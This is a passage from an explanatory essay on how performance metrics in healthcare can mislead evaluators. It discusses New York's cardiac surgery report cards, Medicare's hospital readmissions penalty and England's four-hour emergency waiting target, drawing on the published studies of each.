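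Doctors reported that this was happening. Dranove and colleagues cite a survey by Schneider and Epstein in which 63% of cardiac surgeons said that the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said that it became harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. But the survey doesn't show how many patients surgeons turned away, or whether those patients were worse off. Perhaps surgeons had previously operated on too many people who were too ill to benefit.

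### Following everyone who had a heart attack

Dranove and colleagues needed a group of patients that surgeons couldn't select, so they studied elderly people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. People who survive a heart attack nearly always go to hospital as an emergency, whereas most bypass operations are planned, which gives surgeons time to turn patients down. Heart-attack patients are also likely candidates for a bypass. In 1994, 16% of elderly heart-attack patients had one within a year.

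The data came from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, and covered about 1.77 million heart-attack patients from 1987 to 1994. Dranove and colleagues used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in states without report cards from the change in states with them. They treated the policy as starting in 1991 in New York and 1993 in Pennsylvania, then tried 1993 for both because New York hadn't published surgeons' figures until 1992. They compared the two states with every other state and, as a check, with only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey.

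Dranove and colleagues judged how ill patients were by what Medicare had spent on their hospital care in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier spending fell by 7.0% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and rose by 0.1% in the other states, a difference of 7.1 percentage points. Among all heart-attack patients, it rose by 8.5% in the two states and by 9.4% elsewhere. So bypass patients had become healthier relative to those in other states, while heart-attack patients as a whole had barely changed by the same comparison. After controlling for the type and location of hospitals, they estimated that bypass patients' earlier hospital use had declined by between 3.7% and 5.3%.

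They also found a change that could have helped patients. If very ill people gain the most from a good hospital, public death rates might guide them to one. Using teaching hospitals as a rough stand-in for good ones, Dranove and colleagues found that bypass patients there remained about as ill as before, while those at other hospitals became much healthier. Heart-attack patients at teaching hospitals became sicker, by roughly 13% when measured by earlier spending. (The increase was smaller, and not statistically significant, when measured by earlier days in hospital.)

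The effects on treatment and health differed sharply between heart-attack patients who had been in hospital during the previous year, about 29% of the total, and those who hadn't. The table gives the estimates that treat 1991 as the start of New York's policy. In angioplasty, an alternative to bypass, a doctor opens the blocked artery from inside with a small balloon.

| Effect of report cards within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients (no hospital stay in the year before) | Sicker patients (hospital stay in the year before) |
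|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass | +0.81 percentage points | +0.16 points (about zero) |
| Had an angioplasty | −1.73 points (not significant) | −1.50 points |
| Hospital spending | +2.9% | +6.2% |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.20 points | +2.07 points |
| Returned with another heart attack | −0.15 points (not significant) | +0.40 points |
| Died | +0.37 points (not significant) | +0.35 points (not significant) |

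Healthier patients had more bypasses and slightly less heart failure. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, no increase in bypasses and worse health afterwards. Care cost more for both groups. About 9.4% of all heart-attack patients returned with heart failure in 1994, so an increase of two percentage points is large. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Dranove and colleagues found a significant increase of 0.82 percentage points among sicker patients when they dated the policy from 1993 in both states, but the estimate in the table shows no clear effect.

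The drop in angioplasties can't explain the whole rise in heart-failure readmissions, even if each missing angioplasty led to one. Out of every 1,000 sicker patients, 15 fewer had an angioplasty and about 21 more returned with heart failure. Delays may have contributed, since fewer patients had a procedure within a day of arriving. Dranove and colleagues also suspect changes in care that they couldn't observe. The figures are easier to reconcile when the comparison uses only the three neighbouring states. In that version, out of every 1,000 sicker patients, 10 fewer had a bypass, 20 fewer had an angioplasty and 15 more returned with heart failure. The rise in spending was also smaller and no longer statistically significant.

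Only two states had these report cards, so any other change in their heart care at the same time could be mistaken for an effect of the policy. Dranove and colleagues checked for this by allowing the two states to follow their own trend, and they still found the increase in complications among sicker patients.

### The same method on surgical patients only

Dranove and colleagues then repeated their analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done. Using the same method, states and years, they now estimated that report cards reduced one-year mortality by about one percentage point. An evaluator who counted only bypass patients would have concluded that report cards saved lives, even though the analysis of all heart attack patients found no fall in deaths and more heart failure among the sicker ones.

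This error comes from counting deaths in a group whose membership the policy itself changes. It differs from rewarding a bad metric or forgetting to measure an outcome. Death within a year is a sensible measure and is hard to fake.

Dranove and colleagues are probably too confident in attributing the fall in deaths after bypass entirely to surgeons choosing healthier patients. Deaths fell among patients with an earlier hospital stay as well as among those without one. If selection explains the whole fall, surgeons must have used signs of health that don't appear in the previous year's hospital records. They could well have done so, since they examine their patients, but some may also have become better at operating. Even if they did, the heart-attack results would still count against the policy.

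Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that report cards reduced the welfare of patients and society, "at least in the short run". Their data cover at most the first four years of the policy, too short a time for many weak surgeons to leave or for others to improve their skills. They don't conclude that report cards are harmful in general. They suggest publishing results for everyone with a given illness, so that surgeons can no longer remove a patient from the count by declining to operate. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign of selection there. This only mildly supports the idea, because those report cards used cruder records and probably had little influence on doctors.

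MDedge reports that Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein studied New York's data from 1989 to 2002 and found that surgeons with poor grades were more likely to retire or stop practising. Hospitals' shares of patients didn't change, so the pressure on surgeons apparently didn't come from patients avoiding badly rated hospitals. Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* compared regions between 1994 and 1999. Only New Jersey, the one region to start a programme during those years, had a significant fall in risk-adjusted deaths. This is encouraging, but the study counted only patients who had bypass surgery, so the selection of healthier patients could have produced the same pattern.

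### Sicker patients on paper, and access to surgery

Risk adjustment can also go wrong because hospitals supply the records. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that New York hospitals recorded several risk factors much more often after the programme began. Consider again the surgeon who lost 6 patients out of 200 when the model expected 8 deaths. If her hospital records more cases of lung disease and the model now expects 10, her adjusted rate drops from 2.25% to 1.8%, though the same six people died. The hospital may be exaggerating, or it may be writing down real illnesses that it used to leave out. The adjusted rate falls either way. (The same difficulty arises with Medicare's penalty for hospital readmissions.)

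This finding weakens Hannan's 41% figure, which depends on recorded risk factors, but it barely affects the 2003 results. Dranove and colleagues measured illness by patients' hospital use before the heart attack or operation, which a surgeon can't alter by filling in a form differently, and took deaths from Medicare's files.

Peterson and colleagues (1998) offered evidence that patients had not lost access to surgery. According to California Healthline's summary of the study, *CARDIAC CARE*, the share of New York's bypass patients who had the operation in another state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, and elderly New Yorkers with heart attacks became more likely to have a bypass. Deaths after bypass fell by 33% among New York's Medicare patients and by 19% nationally, which suggests that more than half of New York's improvement would have happened without report cards.

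These results count against the idea that surgeons were turning away large numbers of patients or sending them out of state, but they don't refute the finding of selection. Dranove and colleagues also found that the bypass rate among heart-attack patients rose by 0.6 percentage points on average, but all of the increase was among healthier patients. Likewise, the total share of patients leaving the state can fall while more of the very ill leave. Peterson and colleagues' death rates cover only people who had surgery, so they can't show whether sicker heart-attack patients were worse off.

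### Leaving the most ill patients out of the count

New York later extended public reporting to angioplasty, where doctors faced the same temptation. The most difficult cases are heart-attack patients in *cardiogenic shock*, whose hearts suddenly can't pump enough blood to keep their organs working. Renato Apolito and colleagues found that, among 545 such patients, those in New York were less likely than those elsewhere to have an angioplasty and waited longer for a bypass, as Health Imaging's *AHJ* reports.

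The state responded by removing shock patients from its published angioplasty results, as a trial in 2006 and 2007 and permanently from 2008, according to Relias Media's *The Double-edged Sword of Public Mortality Reporting*. Doctors then became 28% more likely to perform angioplasty on these patients, whose death rate fell by 24%, according to research summarised in Periop Leader (2016). Sripal Bangalore and colleagues compared New York with Michigan, which has no public reporting. They report in Healio's *Rates of invasive treatment for cardiogenic shock lag in NY* (2016) that invasive treatment became more common in New York after the change but remained less common than in states without public reporting.

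The increase is good evidence that publication had been holding doctors back, because the new rule changed which patients counted in the published figures but not which treatments were available. But excluding shock patients also means the figures no longer show when a hospital treats them badly, and it gives doctors some reason to record borderline cases as shock. The state can limit both problems by continuing to track these patients without ranking hospitals or doctors on their results.

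Later comparisons between states give less clear evidence of harm. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support* (2019) examined devices that help a failing heart pump blood. In states with public reporting, shock patients received these devices less often and were more likely to die in hospital. Patients whose shock followed a heart attack also received them less often, but their death rate did not differ significantly from that in states without reporting. The two groups of states may differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a change of rules within one state.

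Leivaditis and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that public reporting has modestly improved outcomes, and that its most consistently documented side effect is reluctance to treat high-risk patients. They describe a survey in which 66% of New York's cardiac surgeons said they would be less willing to perform a high-risk bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, for which the state published no results. Their narrative review does not formally assess bias in the studies it covers, and its main figure for improvement is still Hannan's 41%.

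## Medicare's penalty for hospital readmissions

Medicare introduced a penalty for hospitals whose patients come back soon after going home. A hospital can't turn away someone who is struggling to breathe as easily as a surgeon can decline a planned bypass, but its staff have some choice in how they classify the stay and which illnesses they list on the bill. Both choices turned out to matter for judging the penalty.

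A patient's early return to the hospital can mean that doctors discharged the patient too soon, or that nobody explained the new medicines. Congress created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program in March 2010, and Medicare imposed the first penalties in October 2012. They covered readmissions of patients with a heart attack, heart failure (a heart too weak to pump enough blood) or pneumonia. Medicare later added chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lung disease), hip and knee replacements, and bypass surgery. The maximum penalty began at 1% of a hospital's Medicare payments and later rose to 3%.

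### How Medicare works out the penalty

Medicare calculates a hospital's readmission rate for each condition as the share of patients discharged alive after an inpatient stay who had another, unplanned inpatient stay within 30 days, for any reason. *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission After Hospitalization* reports that hospitals' readmission rates for heart failure between 2009 and 2012 ranged from 17.1% to 30.7%, with a median of 22.9%.

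Those rates are already adjusted for age, sex and other illnesses. In *The Effect of the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, Albritton, Belnap and Savitz (2017) explain that Medicare then compares each hospital with the national average over three years and penalizes those with a ratio above 1. They point out that about half of all hospitals will therefore always be penalized, however much they all improve. The share is higher in practice because a ratio above 1 for any one condition is enough. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, it was about 80%, up from 78% the year before (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions*). The number of hospitals penalized was 2,334 (Scheetz, 2026, *CMS penalizes 2,334 hospitals for high readmissions*). The increase doesn't show that care got worse, since a hospital's ratio depends on how all the others did.

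The programme looked successful at first. Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, found that readmissions for heart failure were flat from 2006 until the programme was announced. They then fell by 0.085 percentage points a month until the penalties began, and more slowly after that. Readmissions for heart attack and pneumonia followed a similar pattern. Earlier researchers had found that readmissions fell more for the targeted conditions than for others, for Medicare patients than for other patients, and at hospitals subject to the penalty than at exempt ones. People began to cite the programme as proof that financial incentives can change how hospitals behave.

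Most of the fall in readmissions came between the announcement and the first penalty. Hospitals may have prepared early, since later penalties would depend on their results in that period. But anything else that changed during those 30 months could also have caused the fall.

### More diagnoses on each claim

In January 2011, most hospitals switched to a new electronic form for billing Medicare, which had room for 25 diagnoses instead of nine or ten. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) found in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions* that 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses in November 2010. Two months later, 70% listed eleven or more.

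As with the records of New York's surgeons, when hospitals list more illnesses for each patient, the risk model predicts more readmissions, so the adjusted rate falls even if the same patients return.

To measure the effect, Ody and colleagues calculated the rate twice across about 7 million admissions for the three original conditions, once with every diagnosis and once with only the first nine on each claim. The two rates were almost identical until December 2010 and then diverged. With every diagnosis, the adjusted rate fell by 0.18 points a year before the programme and by 1.22 points a year between the announcement and the first penalties, an acceleration of 1.04 points a year. With only nine diagnoses, the decline accelerated by 0.54 points a year. The new form therefore produced 48% of the apparent improvement.

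Using only nine diagnoses is a reasonable correction, because hospitals tended to list the illnesses that most affected the risk score near the top, both before and after the switch. Even with this correction, there was a real decline, with readmissions falling by an extra 0.54 points a year, or 1.35 points over the 30 months. Khera and colleagues also found that raw readmission rates fell, which a change in risk adjustment cannot cause.

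The longer lists of diagnoses were mostly not the result of gaming. Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity*, studied 48 million discharges and found that the number of illness categories per patient jumped by about 18% on 1 January 2011. The jump was nearly the same for conditions with a penalty (17.7%) and without one (17.9%), and patients' average age didn't jump. The extra diagnoses also made predictions of readmission slightly more accurate, so many of them must have described real illnesses that the old form had no room for. Gaming would also have been difficult because the programme's risk score depends largely on diagnoses from the year before the admission.

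Sukul and colleagues found that after hospitals qualified for a separate payment for using electronic records, they recorded about 0.2 more illness categories per patient for the penalised conditions and slightly fewer for the rest. The increase was less than half the jump in January 2011 for the same conditions, but this pattern is harder to explain innocently. It may reflect an incentive to make patients look sicker, or hospitals may have kept more careful records for the conditions that could bring a penalty.

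### What happened where there was no penalty

Readmissions might have fallen after 2010 even without the programme, so researchers estimated its effect using difference-in-differences, as in the study of surgeons' report cards. This method assumes that the affected group and the comparison group would have changed by the same amount without the policy, and that the policy didn't affect the comparison group.

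"The same amount" can mean the same number of percentage points or the same proportion, and the choice matters here because the penalised conditions started with higher readmission rates. Suppose 20% of heart-failure patients and 15% of other patients are readmitted, and better home nursing cuts both rates by a tenth. The first falls by 2 points and the second by 1.5. Anyone comparing the falls in points would attribute the extra half point to the penalty, although better nursing caused all of both falls.

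Ody and colleagues measured the change in readmissions in both percentage points and proportional terms, using nine diagnoses throughout. Readmissions for the penalised conditions fell by 0.22 percentage points a year more than those for other conditions at the same hospitals, a statistically significant difference. In proportional terms, the extra fall was about 0.5% a year and was not significant. They also compared the penalised hospitals with critical access hospitals, which are small, rural and exempt from the programme, and found no significant difference on either measure.

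These results don't rule out an effect. In the proportional comparison with other conditions, the confidence interval extends to an extra fall of 1.3% a year, which would be roughly 0.7 points over the 30 months from a starting rate of about 20.5%. Hospitals may also have improved care for everyone, for example by telephoning all patients after discharge, in which case the penalty would have helped the comparison groups too. Ody and colleagues conclude that the programme either had no effect or caused a general fall about half as large as earlier estimates.

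### Hospital stays that don't count as admissions

A patient with chest pain may spend a night on an ordinary ward without the hospital admitting her. The hospital bills the night as an *observation stay*, which Medicare classes as outpatient care. The stay doesn't count as a readmission. It also doesn't count as a first admission, so the rate excludes whatever happens to her over the next 30 days.

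The two exclusions can push the rate in opposite directions. Suppose a hospital admits and discharges 100 patients and 22 come back. If it puts two of the 22 under observation when they return, the numerator falls to 20 and the rate falls from 22% to 20%. Suppose instead that it puts the 20 patients with the mildest illnesses under observation from the start, and that two of them are among the 22 who come back. The numerator then falls by two and the denominator by 20, so the rate rises to 20 out of 80, or 25%. Counting only observation stays that follow a discharge would miss the second effect.

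Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022) counted both in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*. They analysed 8.9 million hospital stays from a 20% sample of Medicare claims, comparing the three original conditions with others whose readmission rates had followed a similar trend before the programme. They used only the first nine diagnoses, so their starting figure excludes the effect of the new form. The table compares the period before the law passed (January 2009 to March 2010) with the period after penalties began (October 2012 to December 2015).

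| Share of patients returning within 30 days | Before | After | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inpatient stays only** | | | |
| Penalised conditions | 22.14% | 20.65% | −1.48 |
| Other conditions | 18.24% | 17.11% | −1.13 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −0.35 |
| **Observation stays included** | | | |
| Penalised conditions | 23.32% | 22.66% | −0.66 |
| Other conditions | 18.58% | 17.82% | −0.76 |
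| Difference-in-differences | | | +0.10 (not significant) |

Someone who looked only at the first row would credit the penalty with a fall of 1.48 points. Subtracting the change in other conditions leaves a fall of 0.35 points, which Sabbatini and colleagues estimate means about 40,000 fewer hospital stays a year. When they included observation stays, the original 1.48-point fall shrank to 0.66 points, and the penalised conditions no longer improved more than the others. The confidence interval for the last row runs from −0.14 to +0.33, so a small benefit remains possible.

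Another of their calculations counts observation stays as returns to hospital (the numerator) but not as first stays (the denominator). The fall for the penalised conditions is then 0.72 points, almost as small as in the full version, but the difference-in-differences is still −0.31. (The confidence interval printed for that figure contains an error, so its precision is unclear.) The fall therefore shrinks because returns under observation are counted, but the advantage over other conditions disappears only when first stays under observation are counted too.

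A rise in observation stays for other conditions may help explain this. They grew from 14% to 21% of all stays for those conditions, and observation patients were less likely to return than admitted patients. Because observation patients weren't counted as inpatients, the remaining inpatients were sicker on average. This hid part of the improvement for the other conditions and made the penalised conditions look better by comparison. It can't be the whole explanation, because Sabbatini and colleagues got nearly identical results when they compared the penalised conditions only with conditions for which observation stays were rare.

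They also compared penalised hospitals with exempt ones. Readmissions fell by about half a point more at the exempt hospitals, whether or not observation stays were counted. It is more likely that the two groups were on different trends anyway than that the penalty made things worse. Still, the result makes it harder to attribute the general decline to improvements that spread from the penalised conditions, as does a similar fall in Canada, which had no such programme.

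### Why observation stays increased

Doctors can avoid a readmission by placing a patient under observation instead of admitting them. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department*, which covers three large states, reports that 89% of patients with an unplanned admission came in through the emergency department, where staff can often choose between admission and observation. But the evidence that doctors used this choice to escape the penalty is weak.

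Other Medicare rules gave hospitals a stronger reason to treat patients as outpatients. From 2009, private contractors audited claims nationwide and refused payment for short inpatient stays that they thought should have been outpatient care. From October 2013, the "two-midnight rule" advised hospitals that admission was generally inappropriate for a stay crossing fewer than two midnights. The audits and the rule applied to all conditions. Wright, Parrish and colleagues (2023), several of whom also worked on Sabbatini's study, compare the amounts involved in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays*. They note that the auditors identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments in 2013, about seven times the $521 million in readmission penalties in 2022.

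Wright and colleagues found that observation stays rose only slightly more for the penalised conditions (from 2.15% to 3.95% of stays, or 1.80 points) than for the comparison group (from 4.16% to 5.83%, or 1.67 points). If hospitals had mainly been avoiding the penalty, the difference should have been much larger. Routinely switching patients to observation to avoid the penalty would also usually lose a hospital money, because reclassifying an admission can cost it more than 75% of the payment for that stay, while the average readmission penalty in 2018 was 0.64% of Medicare patient revenue.

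Albritton and colleagues looked for signs that hospitals were gaming the 30-day cutoff. A hospital that wants to avoid a readmission has a reason to keep a returning patient under observation instead of admitting them on day 29, but not on day 31. The researchers examined 19,815 observation stays after heart failure and found no jump at the cutoff in the number of stays or their average length. At hospitals that had escaped the penalty, stays just before the cutoff lasted about an hour longer than those just after it. This could reflect gaming by the hospitals that were best at it, but the difference disappeared under other reasonable statistical models.

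Most of the distortion in the readmission rate seems to come from a new billing form and from auditors who had nothing to do with the penalty. Investigators who looked only for cheating could have cleared the hospitals and still accepted a reported fall more than twice its true size.

### Deaths after discharge

The most serious worry about the penalty is that hospitals might refuse to readmit patients who need hospital care. A patient who dies at home soon after discharge can't be readmitted, so a death can even lower the hospital's readmission rate. In 2018, two teams studied deaths among Medicare patients over almost the same years and reached opposite conclusions.

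Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, divided the ten years from April 2005 into four periods of 30 months, two before the programme was announced and two after. They asked whether deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster after the announcement than they had between the first two periods. For heart failure, the death rate had already risen by 0.27 percentage points between those periods. It rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and by a further 0.52 points once the penalties began, exceeding the earlier increase by 0.22 and 0.25 points. For pneumonia, the changes in the death rate exceeded the earlier change by 0.22 and 0.40 points. Deaths after a heart attack fell relative to the earlier trend when the programme was announced. The increases in deaths occurred mainly among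 patients who hadn't returned to hospital, as one would expect if hospitals were turning people away. According to The Hospitalist's *hospital readmissions reduction program may be doing more harm good*, the team called the possibility that the programme had caused these deaths "most concerning".

Khera and colleagues tracked monthly death rates from 2006 to 2014 and tested whether the slope changed in April 2010 or October 2012. They found no significant change in deaths after discharge for any of the three conditions. Deaths after heart failure were rising, but the rise had begun in 2007, three years before the programme.

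The starting date of that rise matters because Wadhera and colleagues' first period ends in September 2007. Suppose the death rate for heart failure was flat until January 2007 and then rose by 0.007 points every month, the pace that Khera and colleagues estimated, with no change in 2010. The average would rise by 0.16 points between the first and second periods, because the rate was flat for most of the first, and by 0.21 points between the second and third. Wadhera and colleagues' method would show an acceleration of 0.05 points, about a quarter of the 0.22 points they found, even if the policy had no effect. It would show a larger acceleration if the death rate had been falling before 2007, as it may have been according to Khera and colleagues' imprecise estimate for 2006.

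For heart failure, the two sets of results are closer than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues estimated that the monthly rise steepened by 0.006 points after the announcement, with a confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.015. Because the excess builds up gradually from zero, its average over the next 30 months is 15 times the change in slope. Their estimate therefore implies an average of 0.09 extra points, with a range from −0.03 to 0.23, which just includes Wadhera and colleagues' estimate of 0.22. Only Wadhera and colleagues' result was statistically significant, but an effect of 0.2 points would be compatible with both.

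For pneumonia, the studies do disagree. The same conversion gives a range from −0.18 to 0.03, well below 0.22. The baselines again differ. Wadhera and colleagues found almost no rise before the programme (0.04 points between periods), so any later rise looked new. Khera and colleagues found a steady rise that would add 0.15 points in 30 months. This difference in baselines explains only part of the gap, and the rest probably comes from differences in how the teams selected hospital stays and adjusted for illness.

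The time window each team chose also matters. Suppose that 4 of 100 patients die in hospital and 8 of the remaining 96 die within 30 days of discharge, a rate of 8.3%. If one of the four goes home to die instead, 9 of 97 die after discharge and the rate rises to 9.3%, though the total is still 12 deaths. Khera and colleagues found a shift in this direction for heart failure between 2006 and 2014. The raw death rate in hospital fell from 4.3% to 3.5%, while the rate after discharge rose from 7.4% to 9.2%.

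Counting from the day of admission avoids this problem. When Wadhera and colleagues counted all deaths within 45 days of admission, they found no significant increase associated with the start of the penalties for any of the three conditions. They concluded that further research was needed to establish whether the policy had caused the deaths after discharge. Khera and colleagues found no change in trend when they combined deaths in hospital and after discharge, or when they counted deaths within 30 days of admission.

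One result in Khera and colleagues' study is less reassuring than their overall conclusion. Before the programme, deaths in hospital were falling steadily for heart attack and heart failure. After the announcement, the decline almost stopped, and the change was statistically significant for both conditions. Had the earlier trend continued, the death rate in hospital by October 2012 would have been about 0.6 percentage points lower for heart attack and 0.4 points lower for heart failure. The decline resumed under the penalties, which is hard to explain if the penalties caused the pause. The combined measures showed no such change in trend, so this is not strong evidence of harm, but an evaluator who looked only at deaths in hospital would have had reason for alarm.

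Different groups of patients may also have fared differently. *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* compares deaths after a heart attack with projections based on the years before the programme. By the penalty period, the death rate among Black patients was 1.52 points lower than projected, though the confidence interval nearly reaches zero, while the rate among white patients was about as projected. This difference would not be visible from readmission rates alone, which changed by similar amounts in the two groups.

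### Returns that still don't count

Medicare's penalty still depends only on inpatient readmissions. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, counted every return within 30 days at one hospital network in Milwaukee between 2015 and 2023. They found 11,633 returns after 76,936 admissions for conditions covered by the programme. Of these returns, 72.7% were inpatient readmissions, 19.8% were emergency department visits and 7.5% were observation stays, so the metric missed more than a quarter. Pyakuryal and colleagues want Medicare to count all returns. Their figures come from a single network and aren't broken down by year, so they can't show whether the penalty increased the uncounted returns. An emergency department visit that ends with the patient going home may also be good care, which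 is a reason to track such visits without penalising them.

Recent changes to the penalty have mostly affected which patients count. It originally counted only patients in traditional Medicare, but more than half of beneficiaries are now in Medicare Advantage, which covers them through private insurers. *CMS finalizes 2.3% hospital pay bump, mandatory joint replacement model*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes rules from July 2026 that add these patients and shorten the measurement period from three years to two. Readmissions after sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, will affect payments from fiscal 2030, after hospitals have received confidential reports for two years.

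Medicare already has a broader measure, excess days in acute care, which includes time spent in the emergency department and under observation as well as readmissions. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, adopts a version for diabetes in its fact sheet on the same rules. That version is part of a separate programme that cuts payments to hospitals for failing to report data or meet its other requirements. If hospitals lose nothing by scoring badly on it, the measure can serve as a check on the readmission rate.

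The estimates below use different periods and methods, so they can't be added together.

| Channel | Study | Estimate | Effect on the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inpatient readmissions (the rewarded metric) | Sabbatini and colleagues | Down 1.48 points for penalised conditions | The programme looks successful |
| Diagnosis coding | Ody and colleagues | Extra decline shrinks from 1.04 to 0.54 points a year | About half of the improvement disappears |
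| Conditions and hospitals without a penalty | Ody and colleagues | No significant difference in proportional terms | The remaining decline may have other causes |
| Observation stays | Sabbatini and colleagues | Fall shrinks from 1.48 to 0.66 points; difference-in-differences moves from −0.35 to +0.10 (not significant) | No clear benefit from the penalty remains |
| Growth of observation stays by condition | Wright and colleagues | Up 1.80 points for penalised conditions, 1.67 for others | Gaming is unlikely to be the main cause |
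| Deaths within 30 days of discharge | Wadhera and colleagues | Heart failure up 0.22 and 0.25 points beyond the earlier trend; pneumonia up 0.22 and 0.40 | The programme may have done harm |
| Deaths within 30 days of discharge | Khera and colleagues | No significant change of slope | The case for harm weakens |
| Deaths counted from admission | Wadhera and colleagues; Khera and colleagues | No significant increase within 45 days when penalties began; no change of trend within 30 days | Harm remains unproven |
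| Emergency and observation returns | Pyakuryal and colleagues | 27.3% of returns at one network | The metric is incomplete, but the verdict on the penalty is unchanged |

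## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

Tracking more outcomes can also strengthen the case for a policy. Doctors in English emergency departments complained that a four-hour limit on waiting distorted their decisions, and hospital records suggest they were right, but the limit also appears to have saved lives. England's waiting-time target for planned treatment is harder to judge, because hospitals can shorten the waiting list without treating anyone, and the published figures don't show how often this happens.

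### The four-hour limit in emergency departments

The government announced a limit on emergency waiting times in 2000 and began enforcing it in 2004. Hospitals had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered this share to 95% in November 2010. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) reports that managers whose hospitals kept missing the target were likely to lose their jobs. In 2011/12, a hospital that fell below 95% in any week was also fined about $300 for each patient who had stayed longer than four hours, more than twice the average of $140 it received for treating a patient. Hospitals installed computer systems that warned doctors when a patient had been waiting for a certain time, such as three hours.

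Some hospitals met the target in ways that did little for patients. In 2006, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described reports of hospitals bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations while the government was measuring performance. Patients also reportedly waited in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours. A medical student quoted by Gruber and colleagues complained that managers appeared as a patient's stay approached three and a half hours and cared only about getting the patient out of the department. But a nurse remembered the years before the target as worse, with people lying on trolleys for 12 hours.

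### Estimating the effect from a spike

The target began everywhere in England at once, and nobody had collected systematic data on waits before 2004. Without a comparison group or an earlier period, researchers couldn't use difference-in-differences. Gruber and colleagues instead used a large spike in the number of patients who left the department just before four hours.

The researchers used a *bunching estimate*. An analyst fits a smooth curve to waits well away from the four-hour limit, where the target should have had little influence, to estimate how many patients would have left at each time without it. More patients than the curve predicts leave just before four hours, and fewer leave just after, because staff hurried some of them through. Suppose the curve predicts that 100 patients would leave in the half hour before the limit and 100 in the half hour after it. If 150 now leave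 before the limit and 50 after it, the target has moved 50 patients.

Gruber and colleagues estimated that the four-hour target cut the time affected patients spent in the emergency department by 21 minutes, or 8%. Patients who left within four hours because of the target spent 59 minutes less there on average.

The effect on deaths is harder to estimate, because the patients who leave just before four hours now include some who would have left later, and those patients may be more or less ill than the rest. In the invented example, suppose that without the target 4 of the 100 earlier patients and 6 of the 100 later ones would die within 30 days. If the 50 patients whom staff hurry are typical of the later group, 3 of them would have died without the target. The analyst would then expect 7 deaths among the 150 who leave before the limit, and if only 6 die, the target has prevented one death.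 But if staff hurry the healthiest half of the later group, only 1 of those 50 would have died without the target. In that case, 5 deaths among the 150 would mean that the target had no effect on deaths, but an analyst who expected 7 would conclude that it had prevented two.

Gruber and colleagues assume that staff did not select patients in this way. They compared the hurried patients with others on several recorded characteristics and found little meaningful difference. This supports the assumption, but doctors may notice things that they don't record, just as New York's surgeons could see risks that the state's model did not include.

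A bunching estimate can also miss harm to patients whose waits are far from the limit. If a doctor leaves someone who arrived an hour ago to finish with someone who arrived almost four hours ago, the first patient's longer wait becomes part of the curve meant to show what would happen without a target. The estimate also describes the effect of the incentive once hospitals had tracking systems, which may differ from the effect of introducing or abolishing the whole policy.

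### More admissions and fewer deaths

Under pressure from the target, doctors ordered more tests, which modestly raised the cost of emergency care. They also admitted more patients to hospital wards instead of sending them home. These extra inpatients used hardly any further resources, so Gruber and colleagues concluded that doctors had admitted them mainly to meet the target. The government's payments to hospitals for inpatient care rose by about 5%.

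These admissions were a distortion because they improved the rewarded metric but apparently did little for the patients. An evaluator who tracked only waits, admissions and costs could reasonably have called the target a failure.

Gruber and colleagues also estimated the target's effect on deaths. Among patients whose waits it affected, deaths fell by 14% within 30 days of the visit and by 3% within a year. The number of deaths avoided was only slightly smaller after a year, but it was a smaller share of the total because far more patients had died of any cause by then.

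Fewer deaths could have come from shorter waits or from the additional admissions. To separate the two, Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients for whom the target had changed one but not the other:

| Patients compared | Effect of the target on waits | Effect on admissions | Effect on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| More and less severely ill | Differed | Similar | Differed |
| Arriving when wards were more and less crowded | Similar | Differed | Similar |

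Deaths fell more where waits fell more, but not where admissions rose more. The comparison by crowding is good evidence that the extra admissions didn't save lives. The comparison by severity is weaker evidence, because severely ill patients may also gain more from extra tests. However, most of the reduction in deaths was among patients with conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment, so faster treatment is the more likely explanation.

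In the clinic model's terms, the target produced padding, but also enough promptness to outweigh it. Gruber and colleagues judged the reduction in deaths cost-effective even after counting the additional tests and admissions.

English hospitals now fall well short of the target. They dealt with 74.9% of patients within four hours in 2025/26 and had not reached 95% since 2013/14, according to National Audit Office findings reported in LBC's *More than 1.7m waited over 12 hours in A&E last year*. The auditors also note that people who wait 12 hours or more are twice as likely to die within 30 days as those who wait two hours. That comparison alone can't show that waiting causes deaths, since the most seriously ill patients often need the longest investigation. The bunching estimate is better evidence, but it doesn't show that stricter fines would reduce deaths by 14% today. Staff can move patients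 through faster only if there is somewhere for them to go, and many hospitals are short of beds.

### How a waiting list gets shorter

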